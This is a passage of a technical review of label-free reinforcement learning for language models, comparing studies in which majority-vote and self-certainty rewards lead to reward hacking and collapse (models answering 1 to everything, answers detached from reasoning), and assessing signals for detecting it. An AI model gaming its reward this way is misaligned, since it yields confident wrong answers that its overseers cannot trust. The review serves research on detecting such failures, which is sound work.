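Zhao and colleagues tested these rewards with their own set-up. The token-level entropy reward made Qwen2.5-1.5B repeat a single character for every prompt after a few updates. In Qwen2.5-3B, it raised accuracy to about the same peak as self-certainty did, but accuracy then fell steadily over two passes through 7,500 problems and responses grew longer. Accuracy under self-certainty stayed near its peak. The unnormalised log-probability quickly shortened the same model's responses and lowered its accuracy. The length-normalised version led Qwen2.5-1.5B to write overly long responses.

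Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test of self-certainty in *Two is better than one*, training with Intuitor for 340 steps on the MATH problems as a baseline for their own method. By the end, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.0% on GSM8K. Training on self-certainty alone had reduced its responses to templates of about 100 tokens, with an entropy between 0.03 and 0.17, meaning that the model was almost certain of every token.

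The table lists the self-certainty runs by length.

| Study | Model | Steps | Passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 58 | 1 | rose by step 10, then flat |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 80 | 1.4 | fell after about step 20 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | about 117 | 2 | stayed near its peak |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | about 270 | 1 (of DAPO) | slow decline |
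| Joarder and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 340 | 5.7 | 0.0% on GSM8K |

The first three runs used the same model, problems and number of problems per step, but accuracy fell within two passes in only some of them. One possible reason is the prompt, which Zhao and colleagues expected to influence Intuitor's training strongly, though they didn't test it separately. Another is the learning rate, which they lowered along a cosine curve towards zero at the end of the run. Accuracy in their run may have levelled off partly because the updates were becoming too small to change the model.

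Joarder and colleagues used the same peak learning rate and also a cosine schedule, but over 340 steps. At step 58, where the main Intuitor run ended, their learning rate was still above nine tenths of its maximum. The collapse therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Intuitor would have failed soon after step 58 under its original schedule. It does show that, at least for this 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewarding self-certainty also leads to the rise and fall when training continues at a substantial learning rate.

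## When accuracy peaks, and what moves the peak

### Steps, passes and updates

Most studies give the time of a peak or a collapse in training steps, but a step is not a fixed amount of training. The DAPO runs of Shafayat and colleagues and the main run of He and colleagues both used 512 responses per step, but with 16 questions in the first case and 64 in the second, so the second run goes through the training set four times as fast. Converting steps into passes allows for this:

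passes = steps × questions per step / questions in the training set

DAPO has 17,398 questions, so a peak at 400 to 600 steps of 16 questions comes after 0.37 to 0.55 of a pass. At 64 questions per step, covering the same number of questions takes 100 to 150 steps, so the decline that He and colleagues saw within a single pass may not have come early. The two runs may have peaked after about the same fraction of a pass.

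When the training set is small, the number of passes can instead overstate how much a model has trained. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,024 questions, with 64 questions per step and eight rollouts per question. Their 31 passes took only 496 steps, about as many as Shafayat and colleagues' model needed to reach its peak.

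A third measure is the number of parameter updates. Training code can split a step's questions into mini-batches and update the model after each one. A step with 64 questions makes one update if each mini-batch holds 64 questions, or 64 updates if each holds one.

The table shows majority-vote runs in steps and passes. The table's runs from He and colleagues all used DAPO and 64 questions per step.

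| Run | Outcome | Steps | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO | peak | 400–600 | 0.37–0.55 |
| The same run, later | answers 1 to every question | 1,200 | 1.1 |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, default settings | past its peak | under 272 | under 1 |
| The same, 16 rollouts per question | collapse | within 220 | within 0.81 |
| The same, 32 rollouts per question | collapse | within 180 | within 0.66 |
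| The same, mini-batches of one question | collapse | within 20 | within 0.07 |
| The same, most stable settings combined | collapse | about 1,000 | 3.7 |
| He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | reward accuracy near zero | by 200 | by 0.74 |
| He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | failure | by 40 | by 0.15 |
| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B on science questions | gain, then collapse | about 500 | about 31 |

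The last entry is approximate because Rahman and colleagues place the collapse after 500 steps, but their appendix gives a run length of 496. The collapse presumably came near the end of the run.

The two runs on DAPO with 32 rollouts per question have fairly similar timing when training is measured in passes over the dataset. Accuracy peaked by 0.55 of a pass in one run and had collapsed by 0.66 in the other. Measured in steps, the first run was still improving long after the second had collapsed. The runs used different models, so the similarity in passes may be a coincidence, and no single measure gives similar timing across all rows of the table.

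Unequal run lengths also affect a comparison of training sets by He and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for one pass on each of four sets, with roughly 8,000, 17,000, 40,000 and 56,000 problems. The runs on the two largest sets showed clear reward hacking, while those on the smaller two were still level or rising at the end. But at 64 questions per step, one pass takes about 125, 270, 625 and 875 steps, so reward hacking had seven times as many steps to develop on the largest set as on the smallest. The runs of equal length on subsets of DAPO are much better evidence that the number of questions matters.

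### Settings that bring the collapse forward or delay it

He and colleagues varied four settings of the majority-vote run, one at a time.

**Mini-batch size** had the largest effect. Training collapsed within 20 steps with mini-batches of one question, lasted longer with mini-batches of 16 and 32, and lasted longest with a single update on all 64 questions. He and colleagues attribute this to stale rewards. The model writes all its responses at the start of a step, and the vote sets their rewards then. After a few updates the model has changed, but the remaining updates still use the old responses and rewards.

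A simpler explanation is that small mini-batches may do harm mostly by increasing the number of updates per step. Twenty steps with 64 updates each make 1,280 updates, and the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000, if it used one update per step as the sweep recommends. Old labels alone are an unlikely cause, because training became more stable when Shafayat and colleagues kept the original model's labels throughout. But their model still wrote new responses at every step, so old responses could be part of the problem. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to the number of updates would help separate these explanations, but the sweep kept the learning rate fixed.

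Increasing **the number of rollouts** made training collapse sooner, even though a vote among 32 rollouts is more reliable than a vote among eight. The run with 32 collapsed within 180 steps and the run with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole pass. He and colleagues argue that more rollouts also strengthen the signal from the majority, and they refer to their formula for the best new model after a step. But that formula multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β) regardless of how many rollouts vote.

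Two other effects could explain the result. In a larger group, the majority vote is less likely to switch to a different answer by chance, so successive updates push in the same direction more consistently. Larger groups are also less often unanimous, so nearly settled questions drop out of the update less often. If each rollout has a 0.9 probability of giving the majority answer, eight rollouts all agree 43% of the time, while 32 all agree 3% of the time. Nobody has measured how much either effect contributes.

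Using fewer rollouts also means sampling fewer responses. The run with eight rollouts produced about 139,000 responses in its whole pass, while the runs with 16 and 32 had produced up to 225,000 and 369,000 when they collapsed. The sweep therefore doesn't show that eight rollouts are safer for the same total number of responses.

**A KL penalty** with a coefficient of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. It brought small early gains but made training more erratic. According to He and colleagues, the reward pulls the model towards certainty while the penalty pulls it back towards the original model, so training swings between the two.

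The penalty was also very weak. Under the single-question theory, it would let the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of exp(200), which is no limit in practice. Limiting the growth to a factor of 100 would require a coefficient of about 0.22, more than 40 times larger. The coefficient of 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used was also too weak to limit the odds in practice. A much stronger penalty might also prevent much of the early improvement, but the failure of a weak penalty is little evidence of how a strong one would perform.

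The 40 steps are also hard to interpret because the run without a penalty used the default settings, which He and colleagues elsewhere call stable for a full pass. They may be using "collapse" here to mean the beginning of the decline.

**Temperature** changes how varied the votes are. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, sampling at a temperature of 0.6 raises the first to 0.66, and sampling at 1.2 lowers it to 0.58. Over a long response, these differences add up. He and colleagues found that at 0.6 and 0.8, entropy fell quickly and label accuracy became unstable. They attribute this to the model settling too early on a majority answer that may be wrong. At 1.2, training stayed stable for longer but reached a lower peak, so they chose 1.0. Zuo and colleagues had also preferred 1.0 to 0.6, although in their failed runs entropy stayed high instead of falling too fast.

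When He and colleagues combined the settings that had worked best, the collapse came at around 1,000 steps. Changing the settings can therefore move the collapse of one model on one training set from under 20 steps to about 1,000. This contradicts the claim in their abstract that the starting model determines the timing "rather than engineering choices". Their results better support a narrower claim about the order in which models collapse. When they changed the mini-batch size or the number of rollouts for seven models, the collapse times changed, but the order stayed roughly the same.

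### The starting model

With the same reward and training set, some models collapsed almost immediately, while others did not collapse during the run. He et al. first compared two pairs of models, each with a base model and a model that had received supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses).

| Model | Earlier training | Result of majority-vote training on DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | base | failed by step 40 |
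| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | supervised fine-tuning | improved at first, collapsed later |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | base | reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | fine-tuning on responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout |

A reward accuracy near zero means that almost every rollout receives the wrong reward. That can't happen while a substantial share of the majority answers are correct, because a correct majority answer gives every rollout in its group the right reward. If Qwen2.5-1.5B's majority answers were right on a fair number of questions at the start, wrong answers must have replaced them, as happened in the model that answered 1 to everything.

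The high value for the distilled model is harder to interpret. In a larger comparison of 11 models, the agreement rate of the distilled model and of the mathematics-trained Qwen models stayed between 0.3 and 0.6. That much disagreement allows for many lucky hits. The distilled model did not collapse within the pass, but it was still far from lock-in when the run ended.

In the larger comparison, further training before the run did not always make a model more stable. The instruction-tuned and base Qwen models both reached full agreement by about step 180. All the Llama models eventually collapsed, but the instruction-tuned version lasted longest, followed by the one with supervised fine-tuning, the mathematics-trained ones and the base model.

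In two pairs of models, the larger one collapsed first. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the 8-billion-parameter version of OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra mathematics training, collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion-parameter version. He et al. suggest that larger models are more sensitive to errors in the reward because they have greater capacity. But two pairs are limited evidence, and the learning rate may also explain the difference, since a rate that suits a small model can be too high for a larger one. Zhao et al. lowered the learning rate when they moved Intuitor to a 7-billion-parameter model. Qwen3 models were more stable than comparable models from the older Qwen2.5 series.

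He and colleagues put these differences down to the "model prior", meaning how well a model's initial confidence matches correctness. They reject initial entropy as the explanation because the base model in both pairs started with higher entropy and did worse. If high entropy left more room for useful reasoning, it should have helped. But this only rules out the idea that high entropy protects a model. The result fits Ding's theory, in which a shared shift grows when the model is undecided on many questions and is held back by questions it answers confidently. In Ding's experiments, collapse became more common as the starting model's entropy rose.

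Rahman and colleagues also found large differences between models. They sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and kept only questions that the model solved at least once and failed at least once. Even on these, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics-trained model, improved on both mathematics and science with majority voting. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while before converging on a single output, and the other models failed entirely.

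The number of wrong labels doesn't seem to explain these failures. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues kept a checker but replaced the correct answer to some questions with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the questions mislabelled, while Llama models got worse at 50% and above. Those labels stayed the same throughout the run, so the model could not earn more reward by making all its answers alike, as it can when a vote among its answers sets the label.

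To test whether earlier training causes the differences, Rahman and colleagues varied it in one model, Llama-3.2-3B. They trained one copy of the base model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned this copy and the original base model on 43,500 mathematics problems in two versions, one with full reasoning and one with only the final solution. They used the official instruction-tuned model as a comparison.

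Under majority-vote training, the instruction-tuned model's scores stayed flat or fell. Fine-tuning on full reasoning made substantial gains possible, especially in the model that had also been trained on the extra mathematics. Training on the same mathematics and then fine-tuning on solutions alone did not produce such gains. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of Qwen with Llama, because these models shared an architecture and differed in known ways.

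The researchers think full reasoning helps because the model learns to write steps that support its answer, and a judge model did rate the reasoning as more consistent with the answers. However, the fine-tuning used only reasoning that ended in a correct answer, so information about correctness entered before the label-free stage began. The experiment also shows that preparation affects whether accuracy rises at all, but this doesn't establish that preparation delays a later peak.

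### Easier questions

Shafayat and colleagues suspected that harder questions make a collapse more likely, so they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the easiest third of DAPO. To choose these questions, they sampled 32 responses per question from the original model. They ranked the questions in two ways, by the share of responses that were correct and by the share that gave the majority answer, which can be measured without knowing the correct answer.

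With either selection, accuracy did not collapse in three passes and reached a level comparable to that from training on all of DAPO with correct answers. Three passes through about 5,800 questions take roughly 1,090 steps, well beyond the 400 to 600 steps at which accuracy had peaked on the full set. Training on the same subsets, chosen with the 7-billion-parameter model, also prevented a collapse in Qwen3-14B-Base within the same training budget.

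The easy third is smaller than the full set as well as easier, and no run used a random third for comparison. Size is unlikely to explain the result, because He and colleagues saw a collapse on random subsets with as few as 512 questions. They used a different model, but their subsets were far smaller than the easy third, which has 5,800 questions.

The agreement rate on the easy questions quickly came close to 1 and settled at around 0.9. Shafayat and colleagues conclude that the model had little left to learn from, which would explain why it didn't learn to exploit the reward. But an agreement rate of 0.9 still leaves some signal. Their update does not divide by the spread of the rewards, so the average push on a question with two competing answers is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the majority answer. This product is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and peaks at 0.25 at p = 0.5,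 so the push would be about a third of its maximum if every question stood at 0.9. It would be weaker if 0.9 were an average over many questions with near-total agreement and a few undecided ones.

The majority answer is also more often correct on easy questions, so the updates that remain are more often right. The two ways of choosing questions could in principle separate these effects, because high agreement does not guarantee a correct answer. But models often get a question right when their answers to it agree, so the majority answers in both selections were probably mostly correct.

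Ding's theory predicts that confidence alone can be enough to prevent collapse. In Ding's simulations, models that started out confident never collapsed, even with much longer training. Under the theory, a larger batch is unlikely to do the same. Batch size affects the size of the accidental shift that starts the collapse, but the critical number of questions depends only on the logarithm of that size. If the shift is ordinary sampling noise, a batch four times as large would halve it, and halving it from 0.01 to 0.005 would raise the critical number by only 15%.

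Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that the model could still collapse on the easy third with more training. They write in the main text that easier questions significantly delay reward hacking, but in the figure caption they write that easier questions prevent it. The results support the claim of a delay.

### Whether every run must collapse

He et al. make the strongest claim about the fall in accuracy. They conclude that collapse is a fundamental limitation of rewards taken from the model's own outputs, and that all such methods eventually fail whatever the settings. Elsewhere in the paper, they write more cautiously that "nearly all settings" got worse and that the pattern may reflect a fundamental limitation. They also report the exceptions for self-certainty and small training sets.

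He and colleagues give a conditional version in the paper and again in an April 2026 presentation, where they call collapse inevitable when confidence no longer matches correctness. This version is easier to defend but less informative. If the only evidence of a mismatch is that accuracy fell, the claim restates the result. It becomes a prediction if researchers measure the match before training and use it to forecast which runs will collapse and when.

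Their theorem doesn't prove inevitability either, because it assumes that majorities never change, while the severe collapses require wrong majorities to replace correct ones.

Not every run collapses, as small training sets show. If every vote becomes unanimous while accuracy is still high, the updates stop and the model keeps that accuracy. Chance disagreements may occasionally restart the updates, but the runs on 32 questions stayed stable, so this needn't do damage, at least within 600 steps.

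A narrower claim is more plausible, namely that accuracy always falls eventually when the training set is large, the reward is based on majority vote and the learning rate stays high. Several long runs support it, including both models that Shafayat and colleagues trained on DAPO and the extended run by He and colleagues. The runs without a collapse are weak evidence against it because they were short. Statisticians call such observations censored. A run that stops at step 270 without a collapse shows only that any collapse would come later.

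Most of the apparent exceptions come from runs that were too short to rule out a later collapse. The distilled Qwen model trained for one pass, or about 270 steps, and the mathematics-trained model of Rahman and colleagues trained for 496. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted about 1,000 steps under the best settings before it collapsed, so neither of the shorter runs shows that its model was different in kind. The run on the easy third of DAPO is the most interesting exception, but at about 1,090 steps it also ended too soon to show that the model would never collapse.

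The runs that did collapse don't establish that collapse is inevitable either. Even if ten independent long runs had all collapsed, the result would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a quarter of such runs never collapsing. The actual runs are also far from independent, since many used small Qwen models on the same mathematics problems. The largest model in these experiments has 14 billion parameters, and Rahman and colleagues say their study didn't test larger models or a wider range of tasks.

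Rahman and colleagues found that using self-certainty as the reward led to a collapse in every setting they tried, which strengthens the case that it eventually does so. The reward had stayed stable in earlier sweeps by He and colleagues, but those made one pass through a much larger set of questions, while Rahman and colleagues repeated 1,024 questions 31 times. The results may differ because of the number of steps, the repetition or the models.

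In October 2026, Wilson and colleagues wrote that it was still unsettled when label-free training works. A direct test of whether collapse is inevitable would train the most stable cases, such as the distilled Qwen model and the easy third of DAPO, for several thousand steps at a constant learning rate with several random seeds. If those runs also collapsed, the narrower claim would have passed its hardest test so far. If some settled at a high accuracy, the next step would be to find out what they had in common before training began.

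## Detecting the fall without correct answers

A few correct answers are enough for a simple safeguard. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the answers only to check the model during training. At the step where accuracy on these problems was best, accuracy on their other test sets was also close to its best. All the sets peaked at nearly the same time in this run, so any of them could have been used to decide when to stop training.

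The check needs many responses per problem. At 30% accuracy, one response to each of 174 problems gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, which could be large enough to hide the start of a decline. With 32 responses per problem, the error from sampling responses drops to 0.6 points or less. The choice of problems also adds error, but this matters less when the same problems are used at every step.

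Early stopping has limits even with good labels. A developer recognises the peak only after accuracy has started to fall, so the training code must save earlier versions of the model. Stopping also preserves only the accuracy the run had reached, which on DAPO was about 75% of the control's final accuracy. And a developer who trains without labels because the hard problems have no known answers will mostly have answers to easier ones. It is encouraging that accuracy on AIME and AMC peaked together even though they differ in difficulty, but nobody has tested whether easy problems can show when accuracy peaks on much harder ones.

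A signal that uses no correct answers should change by the time held-out accuracy starts to fall, and it should not change in the same way when a run is going well.

### Agreement and its saturation

In the DAPO run of Shafayat and colleagues, the agreement rate jumped as held-out accuracy collapsed. An alarm for sudden jumps would have caught this, but probably too late to stop training at peak accuracy. In the main run of He and colleagues, agreement rose both before and after accuracy peaked, so rising agreement alone could not have shown that accuracy was falling.

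An alarm for high agreement has a worse record. On the easy third of DAPO, agreement settled at around 0.9 and accuracy stayed high. On 32 questions, agreement approached 1, again without harming accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues also trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and agreement quickly neared saturation. By the end, for nearly every problem, the model gave the same answer each time, which is what the objective rewards, yet accuracy remained high. They describe this as the same degenerate behaviour as in the DAPO run, but the model must have settled on a separate answer for each problem, because a single answer shared by all of them would have put accuracy close to zero.

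Measuring agreement on questions the model has not yet trained on might remove some of these false alarms. A model that has settled on answers to 32 training questions may not agree with itself on new ones. On a large training set, most questions in a batch are new, so the ordinary agreement rate is already close to this measurement. The easy third would still be a false alarm, since a model can agree with itself on a new question because the question is easy.

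Rahman and colleagues looked at how soon the reward saturates. They define saturation as the first step where the average training reward reaches 99% of its maximum for the run, excluding the last 50 steps. The table shows runs on eight mathematics questions with rewards from correct answers.

| Model | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 by then | Gain on AMC by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points | 18.7 points |
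| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points | 12.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points | 8.8 points |

The Llama model saturated first and gained least. Of the two Qwen models, the one that saturated later gained more on AMC but slightly less on MATH-500. Rahman and colleagues recommend watching for a reward that has levelled off while performance on other tests stays flat, a sign that more training is unlikely to help. Measuring that performance requires labelled tests. It is also hard to tell during training whether the reward has levelled off, because its maximum is certain only when the run is over.

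### Distance from the starting model

In the DAPO run, KL divergence from the original model rose sharply just as accuracy began to fall. This is the best timing reported for any signal that doesn't need correct answers, but the evidence comes from one kind of collapse, in which the model wrote nearly random text before its fixed answer. The original model would almost never have written such text, so the divergence had to be large.

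It's hard to set a threshold for the divergence. In the runs of He and colleagues, the model collapsed on 512 questions but not on 32, yet the divergence was only about twice as high in the run that collapsed. The learning rate and the KL penalty also affect how far a model moves, so a limit that suits one run may be wrong for another.

A damaging change can also be too small to notice in a per-token average. Suppose a model still writes 500 tokens of ordinary reasoning but always ends with the same answer, to which the original model gave a probability of 1%. If nothing else has changed, the log of the probability ratio is about 4.6 (log 100) on the answer token and zero on the others. The average is 0.009, far below the 0.057 of the harmless run on 32 questions. Measuring the divergence separately on the final answer would reveal this change, but that divergence would also be large if the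 model had learned to give a correct answer that the original model rarely gave.

### Entropy, length and repetition

Token entropy has risen in some failures and fallen in others. It was very high after the `\boxed{1}` collapse, but it fell in the majority-vote runs of He and colleagues and dropped nearly to zero in the templates of Joarder and colleagues. Wilson and colleagues saw it rise sharply while their model was still far more accurate than at the start of training.

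A fall in entropy alone is not a reliable warning sign, because training on correct answers also lowers entropy, though more slowly. A rise is more suspicious when the reward favours agreement, because the responses are becoming less predictable while the final answers become more predictable. Computing entropy separately for the reasoning and the final answer would show this difference. In the `\boxed{1}` collapse, entropy would have been high in the text before the box and close to zero inside it.

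Response length and repetition work better as warning signs when models are rewarded for confidence. Models trained this way have cut their responses short, repeated themselves or added an already solved problem. A developer can detect all of these changes by counting the tokens in each response and measuring the share of phrases that occur more than once.

But shorter responses can also be a good sign. When Zuo and colleagues trained a model on the easiest level of MATH-500, its responses became much shorter while its accuracy rose. A developer can therefore use length to decide when to read some responses, but not to work out what is wrong with them.

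### When the reasoning and the final answer disagree

Rahman and colleagues give an example that counting tokens could easily miss. At step 846, the model's reasoning reached the right result, but its final answer was always 0. (The run must have been longer than the 496 steps given elsewhere in the paper.) Majority voting rewards only the final answer, so the model could reach full agreement without losing its ability to solve the problem.

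Comparing the reasoning with the final answer exposes this failure without an answer key. For arithmetic, a program could check whether the last result in the working matches the final answer. For other problems, a second language model can judge whether the reasoning supports the answer. Both checks would also flag the `\boxed{1}` outputs, which contain no reasoning that leads to 1.

Rahman and colleagues use a judge of this kind to measure what they call reasoning faithfulness. The judge sorts each response into aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, depending on whether the working is consistent with the answer and contains what is needed to justify it. In training on eight mathematics questions, a Llama model often gave correct answers that its reasoning didn't support. Its correct responses were aligned much less often than those of Qwen models, and it also generalised less well.

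These measurements come from runs whose reward was based on correct answers. The judge does not need labels, but the main comparison does because it counts only correct responses. On science questions, nearly all responses from every model were aligned, so alignment no longer distinguished the models, but the variety of reasoning among aligned responses still did. The variety among all responses was misleading, because the Llama model kept more of it than the Qwen models on mathematics but performed worse.

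A wrong answer passes the check if it follows from the response's mistaken reasoning. To count the divisors of 360, a response may factor it correctly as 2³ · 3² · 5 and then multiply 3 · 3 · 2 instead of 4 · 3 · 2. The reasoning and the final answer both give 18. A strong judge might notice the error, but it would then be solving the problem itself and supplying information that the trained model did not have.

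### How varied the answers are across questions

A model that gives the same answer to everything has lost a kind of variety that agreement doesn't measure. Entropy can capture it if it's calculated in two ways from the same final answers. The entropy within a question describes how much the rollouts for that question differ. The pooled entropy ignores which question an answer belongs to and describes the spread of all the answers together. With equally many rollouts per question,

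pooled entropy = average entropy within a question + dependence of the answer on the question

The last term is the mutual information between question and answer. It is zero if the distribution of answers is the same for every question.

This example has eight questions with eight rollouts each. At the start, six rollouts for each question give one answer and two give another, and no answer appears under more than one question. The table shows this starting state and four possible later states, using natural logarithms.

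| State | Agreement rate | Entropy within a question | Pooled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75 | 0.56 | 2.64 |
| Each question has its own correct answer | 1 | 0 | 2.08 |
| Four questions keep their own answers, four get the answer 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.39 |
| All eight questions get the answer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each question has its own wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 2.08 |

In a healthy run, the entropy within each question falls from 0.56 to 0, and the pooled entropy falls by the same amount, so their difference stays at 2.08, the natural logarithm of 8. If the model gives the same answer to every question, the pooled entropy and the difference both fall to 0. The agreement rate is 1 in all four later states, so it can't distinguish them, but the pooled entropy can be used to detect the shared answer when it has spread to only half of the questions.

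Ding uses the pooled entropy of a batch as a training bonus and a simpler measure to detect collapse, neither of which needs labels. The simpler measure compares the shares of questions on which the model prefers each of the two possible answers. A run counts as collapsed if the shares differ by more than 0.5, which means that the model prefers the same answer on more than three quarters of the questions.

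However, pooled entropy would not have revealed the failure of Ding's small network, whose answers stayed balanced under the bonus but were no better than chance. Pooled entropy can also fall when a model improves, as when it learns to answer "yes" to a set of questions for which "yes" is right. Answers to mathematics problems are often small whole numbers that repeat across questions, so even a perfect model's pooled entropy will be below the logarithm of the number of questions. Comparing each run's pooled entropy with its starting value on a fixed set of questions would allow for this. It remains unknown whether pooled entropy falls early enough in a pretrained language model to serve as a warning.

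### Majority answers that flip

The signals so far describe the answers at one step, while Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, track how the answers change between steps. Their flip rate is the share of questions whose majority answer differs from the one at the previous step. They also calculate it for a single question over a window of recent steps. If the majorities for the divisor question are 18, 24, 18, 18, 18 and 18, two of the five transitions are flips, so the rate is 0.4 over all five and 0 over the last three.

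Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B on four mathematics benchmarks, with 64 responses per vote. The flip rate rose early, while no answer was yet dominant, and then fell as the responses to each question settled on one answer. On several benchmarks, it fell before single-response accuracy visibly dropped. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of responses while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it had fallen. Lin and colleagues call the period in which the correct answer can still win the vote the "Correct-Answer Extinction Window". It lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on AIME.

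The drop to 3.3% can't describe all the questions, because the same model ended with an accuracy of 52.1% on the benchmark. It presumably covers the questions that got worse or stayed wrong, which the paper used to analyze the window. Selecting questions that ended badly guarantees that the correct answer is rare at the end. The figures are therefore evidence about how the model went wrong on these questions, but not about how often a falling flip rate predicts that it will go wrong on a question.

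Lin and colleagues also argue that average accuracy hides the damage. On MATH-500, they classify 53.8% of problems as degraded for the Llama model and 0.2% as learned. But these figures are inconsistent with the reported rise in overall accuracy from 43.9% to 52.1%. The average loss on degraded problems was 0.63, which alone would lower overall accuracy by 34 points, and only the few learned problems improved on average. The two results can't come from the same responses, so the accuracy scores may come from a different checkpoint or sampling method. Accuracy can certainly fall on some problems while the average rises, but it is uncertain how many problems got worse here.

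The flip rate also falls when the model settles on the right answer to a question. Only 0.8% of Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 problems degraded, so settling was mostly harmless for that model. To distinguish harmful from harmless settling, the method records whether a question's flip rate ever exceeded a threshold and treats the question as high-risk if its answers once competed and now mostly agree. This rule also flags questions on which the correct answer narrowly beat the alternatives.

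Using the signals helped somewhat. Lin and colleagues reduced the reward on unstable questions, gave frequent minority answers a small reward and skipped some updates on high-risk questions. Average accuracy over the four benchmarks was 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, up from 42.3% with ordinary voting, and 59.7% for Qwen3-4B, up from 57.6%. They take the timing as causal evidence that controlling flips is what matters. On AMC and MATH-500, though, variants of their method ended with nearly the same accuracy despite very different flip rates, which suggests that the flip rate is a weak guide to final accuracy.

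The majority answer can also change by chance. Suppose the model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and these probabilities stay fixed. With 64 votes, the majority changes between two steps about 10% of the time. With eight votes, it changes about 41% of the time, so a threshold chosen for one number of votes will not work for another. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their settings need tuning for each dataset. They recommend the signal when initial accuracy is between roughly 30% and 70%. They consider it unreliable when the model can solve almost nothing, and of little use when it can already solve most questions.

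On a large training set, consecutive steps contain different questions. At 64 questions per step, a DAPO question returns only after about 270 steps, so a developer would need to sample a fixed set of questions repeatedly to measure flips. The same set could also help detect when a model starts to answer 1 to everything. Nearly every earlier majority answer would have to change, which should produce a late burst of flips. The warning sign would then be a rising flip rate, whereas Lin and colleagues look for a falling one.

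### Forecasts from the model before training

Some risks can show up before the first update. Initial agreement is the indicator that takes the least compute to measure. Shafayat and colleagues used it to select an easy third of DAPO, and training on that subset did not collapse in three passes. Initial agreement can help assess the training set as a whole, but it can't distinguish a confident wrong answer to a single question from a confident right one.

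Ding built a simulation from the initial couplings of a small network. It predicted poorly whether a run would collapse, but it ranked runs well by risk. For a randomly chosen pair of runs, one that collapsed and one that did not, it assigned the higher risk to the collapsed run with probability 0.87. Two simpler versions of the theory were even worse at predicting whether a run would collapse.

Most of the simulation's errors were collapses it had not predicted. For one starting network, almost no questions were undecided enough for a shared shift to grow under the theory, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding concludes that such measurements are useful for screening but can't guarantee stability.

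Hwang and colleagues forecast which answer will win on each question, but not whether that answer is correct. They can identify questions whose winner is still undecided, and they suggest using labels or extra exploration on those questions.

### Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues compare starting models by what they call the Model Collapse Step, the step of a majority-vote run at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models, they report that those that collapse later gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. The idea is that a model whose confidence tends to match correctness collapses later when trained on its own votes and is also a better starting point for ordinary training.

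The test saves compute, because a developer choosing a model for reinforcement learning otherwise has to train each candidate fully. The order in which the seven models collapsed stayed roughly the same when the training settings changed, so settings that bring the collapse forward could shorten the test. With mini-batches of one question, Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed within about 10,000 responses, a small fraction of a full pass through DAPO. The saving is mostly in generating responses, because such small mini-batches require many more parameter updates per step. If a model doesn't collapse during the test, the result is only a lower bound on when it would.

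Calculating reward accuracy requires correct answers, although the paper presents the measure as needing no labels. The experiments could use the measure because DAPO includes correct answers.

That threshold is also stricter than it looks. With 64 questions per step, a single correct majority raises the step's reward accuracy to at least 1/64, or 1.6%. So without averaging over steps, the measure records the first step at which every majority answer is wrong and nearly all rollouts agree with the majority. A model that answers 1 to everything may still be right on 2% of the questions, in which case it could meet the threshold only on steps that include none of those questions, about 27% of the total.

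Such a step requires almost complete agreement in practice, so saturation of the agreement rate would probably give a similar order for models that collapse on a large, varied training set. By step 200, for example, base Qwen2.5-1.5B had reached both full agreement and a reward accuracy near zero. But saturation can't replace reward accuracy in general. When all the rollouts agree, the agreement rate is 1 whether 80% of the majority answers are correct (a reward accuracy of 0.8) or none is (a reward accuracy of 0).

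Also requiring low pooled entropy would exclude models that have settled on a different answer for each question. The step at which both conditions hold can be found without labels, and it would be much closer to the collapse that He and colleagues want to time. One could test this measure directly by calculating that step for the same seven models and checking whether it predicts the gains from training with correct answers equally well.

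Even with labels, Model Collapse Step comes too late to warn of falling accuracy during a run, because held-out accuracy peaks long before reward accuracy drops below 1%.

### The record of each signal

| Signal | What it detected | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 1% of DAPO, with answers | the peak, at nearly the right step for all test sets | none reported | possible if the labelled problems are much easier |
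| Sudden jump in agreement | the DAPO collapse of Shafayat and colleagues | none reported | a steady rise during a slow decline |
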